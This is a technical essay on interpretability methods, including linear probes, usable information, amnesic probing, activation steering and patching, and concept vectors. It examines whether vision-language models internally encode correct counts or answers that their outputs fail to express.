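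The LessWrong post *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model* describes a small experiment on the same model. The model said that there was a lamp in all 39 pictures without one, but when asked to choose between a lamp and the object actually shown, it answered correctly in 75 of 78 trials. An offset could explain this difference, because a choice between two nouns removes any general preference for "yes". However, the post also traces the margin between "yes" and "no" through the layers, and the curves for present and absent objects are almost the same. If the individual margins overlap as much as the curves, the problem is misalignment in the yes-no question, and a new threshold wouldn't help.

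When the margins overlap, raising the score of one answer corrects some errors but causes others. *Dr. No* (2026) adds a constant to the abstention option's score. With larger constants, VLMs detect nearly all unanswerable questions but also reject more answerable ones. Constants of about one to four gave the best balance.

### More than two answers

When a question has several possible answers, each answer can have its own offset, as the favoured numbers in video counting suggest. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs on such questions, with answers given as a digit on an ordered scale. In one task the models graded eye disease from zero to four, and in another they dated colour photographs to one of five decades. The table gives accuracy in percent.

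| Task | Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 83.0 | 91.0 |
| Eye disease | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.8 | 84.0 | 91.1 |
| Decade | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.8 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
| Decade | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.8 | 27.4 | 69.0 |

About 73% of the eye photographs show no disease, so always answering "0" would score higher than both models do with the short prompt. A probe learns this frequency from its training labels. The detailed prompt closes most of the gap for eye disease, perhaps by shifting the models towards the common grade, although its instruction to reason in two steps could also be the reason. The gap remains large for the decades, which are equally common, so they are better evidence of a problem beyond the offsets.

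Li, Liu and colleagues argue that the probe's direction is misaligned with the output layer, because the layer's digit vectors span only about 1% of the direction's squared length. This is several times what random vectors would give, and a small share can be enough to separate the answers. In the logic task, the cosine between the output direction and the difference between valid and invalid conclusions was only 0.19 to 0.26, or 4% to 7% in squared length. Yet in the 4B model, the output direction separated the conclusions as well as the best probe direction did. Separation depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise along the output direction.

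*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to earlier hidden states, to test models that also take sound as input. In five models, the right answer was readable in the middle layers but faded before the output. In three, a trained probe detected misleading questions but the logit lens never did. The right option, rejecting the question, came second in 23.0% of the misleading cases where it should have come first, compared with 16.7% by chance. Some information therefore reached the final scores, but ranks within a single question can't show whether an offset in those scores hid more.

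### Large counts crowd together

A new threshold also can't help if the hidden states for different answers become too similar. *Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra, 2026) found this in two text models with about 30 billion parameters. Large counts stayed linearly decodable even when the models miscounted, but near the output the average states of neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those of neighbouring small counts.

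Suppose the margin between two neighbouring small counts separates them by four standard deviations. The best threshold then picks the right count 98% of the time. If the distance between the average states shrinks to a quarter while the noise and the output direction stay the same, the separation falls to one standard deviation and accuracy to 69%. Suppressing parts of the late layers raised accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without lowering it on small ones, which suggests that those layers cause some of the errors on large counts.

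In such a case, comparing a probe with the margin could wrongly suggest misalignment. If the probe reads a middle layer, where the counts are still far apart, its AUC will be high and the margin's will be low, even if the output layer has the best possible direction. A second probe on the last hidden state would help distinguish misalignment from crowding, where the counts move too close together before the output layer. If the second probe also does badly, crowding is the probable cause. Crowding is a plausible explanation in VLMs too, because Che, Quan and colleagues found a link between Qwen3-VL-8B's counting accuracy and how cleanly its final states cluster by count.

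## Why decodable information may be neither known nor used

A picture of seven circles contains enough information to work out the count, so finding the count in hidden states computed from that picture is not surprising in itself. A successful linear probe shows more specifically that a linear map can extract the count from those states. It doesn't show that the model extracts the count or that its answer depends on it. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the answer changes.

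### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's mutual information does not depend on how hard information is to extract. Each picture determines its count, so the mutual information between pictures and counts is as high as it can be. By the data processing inequality, no computation on the picture can raise it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. They fix a set 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor *f* turns an input *x* into a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) for every label *y*, and can also make a prediction *f*[∅] without any input. The remaining uncertainty is the average log loss of the best predictor in the set, and the usable information is how much the input reduces it:

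$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, the result is the quantity that linear probes estimate.

Suppose a picture has two places, each equally likely to hold one object or none, and the label is whether the total number of objects is odd. Let *a* and *b* be the number of objects (0 or 1) in the first and second places.

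| *a* | *b* | *a* × *b* | Odd number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

A linear classifier that receives only *a* and *b* can't achieve a lower log loss than it would by predicting 50% every time, so the usable information is zero bits. If a layer adds the product *ab* as a third number, the classifier can compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is 1 for an odd number of objects and 0 for an even number, so the usable information rises to one bit. The mutual information is one bit in both cases.

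Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, but only someone with the key or unlimited computing power can use it. They describe decryption as creating usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable, which is consistent with the inequality. The two descriptions differ only in wording, because the inequality limits Shannon's mutual information, not usable information.

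*Conditional probing* (2021) applies the measure to probes. It points out that with an unlimited reader, no representation is more useful than another if each can be converted into the other without loss. "Layer 20 encodes the count" therefore says more than "the picture shows the count" only for a limited reader. The paper also proposes measuring what a hidden state φ(*X*) adds to a baseline *B*, such as the coloured area:

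$$\text{Perf}([B;\, \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\, \mathbf{0}])$$

The score is the difference in performance between two probes, one given the baseline and the hidden state, the other given the baseline and zeros. It measures what the hidden state adds only if the baseline doesn't already determine the answer. If all the squares in the pictures are the same size, the coloured area determines their number exactly. With area as the baseline, the score would then be zero even for a hidden state that represented number perfectly. Researchers would need pictures in which size and number vary separately.

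### What the labels add

Usable information measures how well the best probe in a chosen set can predict a property, and finding that probe requires labelled examples, which act as a key for decoding the hidden state. A probe for the true count, for example, relies on both the hidden state and hundreds of pictures whose objects a person or program has already counted.

A high probe score shows that a linear probe can decode the information well from a layer's activations. The model's later layers are fixed, and training shaped them for many other purposes, so they may not decode the same information. Alain and Bengio's probes scored well on handwritten digits even when the network was untrained and had learned nothing about digits.

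This objection would be weaker against a method that uses no labels, or one that decodes the information with part of the model itself. Activation patching, described below, takes the second approach.

### More dimensions than pictures

El-Shangiti and colleagues train their linear probes on so few pictures that most of the probes could fit any labels exactly. A linear probe can do this with 936 training states in general position (no accidental alignments) if each state has at least 935 numbers, as in three of the four models.

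| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Weights per count, with bias |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 896 | 897 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| InternVL2-4B | 3,072 | 3,073 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4,096 | 4,097 |

InternVL2-1B falls slightly short, but this hardly helps. A classifier only has to put each picture on the right side of a boundary, which is easier than hitting an exact value. For *N* points in general position and *p* weights, Cover's counting theorem gives the share of all two-way labellings that a linear classifier can fit:

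$$P(N, p) = 2^{\,1-N} \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

With *N* = 936 pictures and *p* = 897 probe parameters, a linear probe can perfectly fit almost every possible two-way labeling of the pictures. The share it can fit falls to half only at *N* = 2*p*, or 1,794 pictures. Accuracy on the training pictures is therefore uninformative for all four models.

A probe that had only memorised its training labels would get about 11% of new test pictures right, so memorisation can't explain the high F1 scores of most true-count probes. A theoretical guarantee would be much weaker. Xu and colleagues derive an error bound for linear regression with inputs and labels scaled to a length of at most one. For 936 pictures and 95% confidence, the bound places the estimate of usable information within about 1.1 of the true value, but the true value can't exceed 0.5.

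Test pictures made by the same program as the training pictures have the same correlates of the count. A transfer test would train the probe on pictures with one colour and test it on mixed colours, or train it on shapes and test it on photographs. If the probe still worked, it would be less likely to rely on a quirk of one set. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model could represent the count along different directions in the two sets. El-Shangiti and colleagues train a new probe for each set, so their scores don't show how well any one probe transfers.

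### Two probes trained on separate data

A table of a probe's errors doesn't distinguish between two possible causes. Suppose a picture shows seven objects and the probe outputs eight. The model's hidden state may resemble its states for pictures with eight objects, in which case the model has probably registered the wrong number. Or the state may not contain enough information to determine the number, and the probe outputs eight only because it must output some number.

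A probe's confidence doesn't show whether it is guessing. When a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly, the weights of a logistic probe trained without a penalty on their size keep growing as training continues. This moves the probe's probabilities towards zero and one, even on pictures where it is guessing.

A split-half test can help explain a probe's errors. Researchers randomly split the training pictures into two halves, train a new probe on each, and compare their outputs on the pictures the original probe got wrong. If both new probes give the same wrong answer, such as eight, the error probably reflects something stable in the hidden state. If they disagree, with one outputting six and the other eight, the original probe's answer was probably arbitrary.

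The probes' agreement has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which can be high. Two probes that guess evenly among nine counts agree 11% of the time. If they guess only among six, seven and eight, because the state shows only that the number is roughly seven, they agree 33% of the time. Probes that agree a third of the time could thus both be guessing the exact count.

Two probes trained on separate halves of the data may agree because both learned the same correlate of number, such as coloured area. Both would then make the same mistake on a picture of seven unusually large objects. Agreement therefore shows that a reading is reproducible, but not that the model represents number. Disagreement may also come from too little data, since each half of El-Shangiti and colleagues' training set has only 468 pictures. A program that draws shapes could supply each probe with 936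 new pictures, as many as in the full set.

The test would be equally useful on pictures where the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, because those pictures are the evidence for an internal-expressed gap. Suppose the correct count is seven and the model outputs "six". If the full probe predicts seven but the two half-probes predict seven and eight, the picture is weak evidence that the model held the right count. Researchers could measure the gap using only pictures on which the half-probes agree, and report how much it shrinks.

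### Properties that a model encodes but doesn't need

Even a property that a probe reads stably and accurately may be irrelevant to the model's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training text models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, on data in which a given property was useless for the task. In one version of the data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. The researchers then trained probes with one hidden layer to tell past from present in other sentences.

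A probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on one model trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% accurate when that model was trained on an equally large ordinary sample (chance was 50%). Accuracies were also nearly equal for probes of whether the subject or object was singular or plural. Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same whether or not the training data made tense useful.

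In a more artificial experiment, Ravichander and colleagues gave models two strings of letters and asked whether both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Its presence was unrelated to the right answer, yet probes detected it well above chance. The probes were less accurate on models with smaller hidden states, perhaps because those models had less room for irrelevant information.

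VLMs have enough capacity to encode information that a task doesn't require, and their vision encoders produce a general description of a picture before the model processes any question. Fedzechkina and colleagues could likewise decode an object's colour when the question was only whether the object was there. In counting tasks, the question is about the decoded property, but a model can still answer without using it. For instance, it can give the usual number of an ostrich's legs even when the number shown in the picture is decodable.

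### Removing a decoded property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the hidden states should harm the answers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used. For a single direction *w*, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

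The probe's score for *h*′ is zero apart from its bias. But the property may also be readable from another direction. If a state has two numbers that both equal the object count, erasing the first leaves the count in the second. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the changed states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did at most one point better than always naming the most common class.

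Any large enough change to a hidden state can cause damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT's word predictions were about 94% accurate.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe before removal | Most common class | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
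| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing the directions that encode part of speech damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions, so the predictions depended on something in the part-of-speech directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because removing it took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing any 738 ruins almost all of its predictions.

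Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, although the result for them depends heavily on the task. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it can't see the word.

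If removing the directions that encode a property makes a model's predictions less accurate, the predictions depended on those directions, but the directions may also encode correlated properties. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed property as extra inputs and retrained its word-prediction step. For part of speech, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that losing that information was enough to explain the drop.

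If removing a property doesn't hurt a model's performance, that doesn't prove the model doesn't use the property. The method removes only what linear probes can detect at one layer, and later layers may rebuild the property from nonlinear traces. Removing part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only six to 13 points.

Applied to counting, the method would remove the true-count directions at the last text token and compare pictures the model counted correctly with pictures it miscounted. If the removal changed the correct answers but not the wrong ones, the model would seem to use the decoded count only when it answers correctly. The test would work best at a layer where the true count is decodable but the stated count isn't yet, because in later layers removing the true count would also remove much of the answer the model is about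 to give. Pang and colleagues hid stones on Go boards from the decoder, which is a coarser version of this test because it removes everything in a token.

### Steering towards the true count

El-Shangiti and colleagues added to the hidden state instead of removing something from it. They ran InternVL2-1B once to get its answer *ŷ*, then ran it again and changed the state *x* of the last prompt token at the layer where the logistic true-count probe worked best. If *w*ᵧ is the probe's weight vector for the true count, *w*ŷ its vector for the model's answer and *n* the number of dimensions, the new state is

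$$\tilde x = x + \alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\sqrt n} \cdot s, \qquad s = \frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y} \rVert}$$

On pictures with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength. On the two sets with one shape per picture, it rose by about six to eight points. Random directions of the same length left accuracy roughly unchanged or lowered it. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction causally affects the answer.

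These are large changes. The added vector is α/√*n* times as long as the original state. With *n* = 896 and strengths α from 5 to 65, it was between 0.17 and 2.2 times as long. Even so, steering was far from reliable. Accuracy on the 234 test pictures rose from 27% to 46%, a gain of about 44 right answers, or one in four of the roughly 171 that were initially wrong.

The result supports the claim that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model already held the right count, because the experimenters supply that count through *w*ᵧ. If the picture shows seven objects and the model says "five", they push the state from "five" towards "seven". The direction would be the same even if the probe read three from that state. A model with no information about the number of objects could therefore give more right answers under this procedure, as long as the direction controlled which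 number it said.

The formula also doesn't define a direction when the model is already right, because *y* and *ŷ* are then equal and the difference between the weight vectors is zero. But in the set with one colour and mixed shapes, accuracy fell below its starting level at a strength of about 45. Changing only the wrongly answered pictures couldn't have caused this, so the experimenters must also have changed some correctly answered ones in a way that the formula doesn't describe.

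Random directions are a weak comparison here. In 896 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so it hardly pushes the state towards any particular count. The comparison shows that arbitrary disturbance doesn't help, but not that pushing towards the true count helps more than pushing towards a wrong one.

### Steering towards a wrong number

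The missing control is to steer towards a number that is neither the true count nor the model's answer. The experiment could keep the numbers themselves from affecting the comparison by using two kinds of picture for which the model gives the same wrong answer and applying the same two steering directions to both.

| Picture and answer | Steered from five towards seven | Steered from five towards three |
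|---|---|---|
| Seven objects, model says "five" | towards the truth | towards a wrong number |
| Three objects, model says "five" | towards a wrong number | towards the truth |

If the model answers "seven" equally often whether or not the picture shows seven objects, the direction controls the answer regardless of the picture. If it answers "seven" more often, or at a lower strength, when there are seven objects, the original hidden state must contribute something that favours the true count.

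That would be evidence that the information was already present, but not necessarily that it was hidden from the output. The true count may already have had the second-highest output score, so a small push in any suitable direction was enough to change the answer. Comparing pictures with similar output scores for the two numbers would distinguish these explanations.

Another version would steer the model towards the count that the probe decodes from each state. Unlike the published procedure, this wouldn't need the true answer at test time, although training the probe would still require labelled pictures. It would test whether decoding the count and steering towards it improves counting. For late layers, the output layer's number vectors would be a useful comparison, since adding them to the final state can produce almost any number without a probe.

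### Moving a count from one picture to another

Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of a model with states from another run. Hasani and colleagues used it to study counting in the text model Qwen2.5-7B and the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with lists of words and pictures of one to nine simple shapes. Their tool, CountScope, inserts the state of a word or image patch into a simple second counting prompt, and the model's own later layers turn that state into a number. CountScope doesn't train a probe on labelled counts, so the objection that the labels supply the mapping from states to counts doesn't apply.

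They measured the effect of moving a count with a *causal influence* score. Let *C*′ be the second context before the change, *C*\* the same context afterwards, *r*′ its original count and *r̃* the number that the hypothesis predicts:

$$\text{CI} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(P(\tilde r \mid C^*) - P(\tilde r \mid C')\big) + \big(P(r' \mid C') - P(r' \mid C^*)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the second picture has three objects and the states come from a picture with seven. If the probability of "seven" rises from 0.02 to 0.62 and that of "three" falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the score is (0.60 + 0.50)/2 = 0.55.

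When Hasani and colleagues exchanged the states of all the image tokens, the answer tended to follow the picture the states came from, with an average score of 0.57. This is weak evidence about how the model counts, because replacing all the image states is almost the same as showing the other picture. Exchanging the states of the question had almost no effect (0.03). That exchange can't have included the final state of the last prompt token, because that state determines the first token of the answer, so the result doesn't conflict with probes that find the count there.

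Smaller patches are more informative. In pictures of 6 × 6 patches with one to five objects, CountScope gave the right total an average probability of 0.58 from background patches and 0.46 from patches with objects. Background patches show no objects, so their information about the total must have come from elsewhere in the picture. This is better evidence of an internal total than the Go-board probes provide, because those probes detect each stone separately.

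In text, successive words in a list also held a running count. The state of the sixth "apple" made the model answer "six" with a probability of 0.96. The pattern was weaker in pictures. For each of the first five objects in order, the model gave the object's own position a probability between 0.34 and 0.76, and the fourth object was more likely to produce "five" than "four".

Hasani and colleagues then moved the last few items of one context into the first positions of another. If the model keeps a running count, it should continue from the transferred number. For example, if the last two items of a five-item source replace the first two items of a four-item target, two original items remain, and the model should answer 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. Neither context has seven items, so the model couldn't get this answer by simply copying a total. For pictures, the average score for this prediction was 0.42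 to 0.43 with two transferred items and 0.49 to 0.51 with three, but only 0.22 to 0.33 with one. The model seems to continue from the transferred count, though not reliably.

Their test of whether counts add linearly is the closest thing to wrong-number steering. They averaged the states of items at each position and added the difference between two positions to a single item. For example, adding the difference between the third and sixth positions should make a third item behave like a sixth. For pictures, the scores were 0.47 for a shift of one position, 0.62 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.25 for four. The target depends on the chosen positions, not on the number of objects in the picture, which supports the suspicion that steering can change a count without using correct information in the state. The evidence is indirect, because this experiment changed the states of objects in a different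 model, while El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the last prompt token.

Successful patching shows that the model's later layers can turn something in the transferred states into a number, which is a stronger result than decodability. But the scores average over all pictures, so they don't show whether the states contained the right count when the model miscounted. Qwen2.5-VL counted only 31% to 44% of pictures with identical shapes correctly. Researchers could test this by taking states only from miscounted pictures and checking whether CountScope produces the true count or the model's earlier mistake.

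An experiment that altered the pictures suggests that the model sometimes lacks a usable total. When Hasani and colleagues drew lines dividing each picture into four regions, accuracy at counting 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0% to 50.4%. Asking the model to reason step by step without the lines gave only 15.3%. The lines seem to help the model split the count into smaller ones. Such a large improvement would be hard to explain if the model had already formed a usable total from the undivided picture and only failed to report it.

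### Adding and subtracting visual concepts

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) steers six VLMs with vectors for objects, visual styles, emotions and abstract concepts. For each concept, the researchers averaged the difference in the last token's hidden state across 100 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without. They then added the resulting vector while the model processed another picture. Unlike the count directions, these vectors don't depend on the right answer for the picture under test. If a model mentions a cat after the researchers add the cat vector, the vector is sufficient to cause the mention, whether or not the picture contains a cat.

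At the best layer, averaged over the models, the added concept appeared in the answer in 75% of cases for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for styles and 25% for abstract concepts. Low success doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, because the average difference may be a poor summary of a concept like "justice", which can look very different from one picture to another.

Deng and colleagues also subtracted object vectors, after which the models mentioned the objects much less often. They interpret this as evidence that the representation is necessary for the mention. Subtraction is a weaker test than the projection that Elazar and colleagues used. If a state has a component of 3 along the cat direction and the vector has a length of 5, subtracting it leaves −2 rather than zero. The model may stop mentioning the cat because the new state indicates that there is no cat.

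Subtraction made the models mention the object less, but Deng and colleagues found that its name received a boost of a million to a hundred million on their measure of output scores. They suggest that the models compensate by paying more attention to the image, and acknowledge that they infer this mechanism from behaviour. A simpler explanation may be that the name was very improbable to begin with. The boosts are too large to be ordinary differences between scores, so they are probably ratios of probabilities. If the name starts with a probability of 10⁻¹² at the measured position, a hundred-million-fold increase brings it only to 10⁻⁴, and the model will still almost never say it.

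Their last experiment shows why use has to be tested separately for each task. They made a vector from geometry diagrams with and without auxiliary lines, the extra lines people draw to solve a problem. Adding it raised the scores of words for relations, such as "parallel", but not of words for actions, such as "connect" or "extend". The vector could influence how a model described a diagram, but it hardly helped the models solve problems, and the best one gained only 1.6 points. Similarly, a count direction that changes the number in an answer may have no effect when the model compares two groups of objects.
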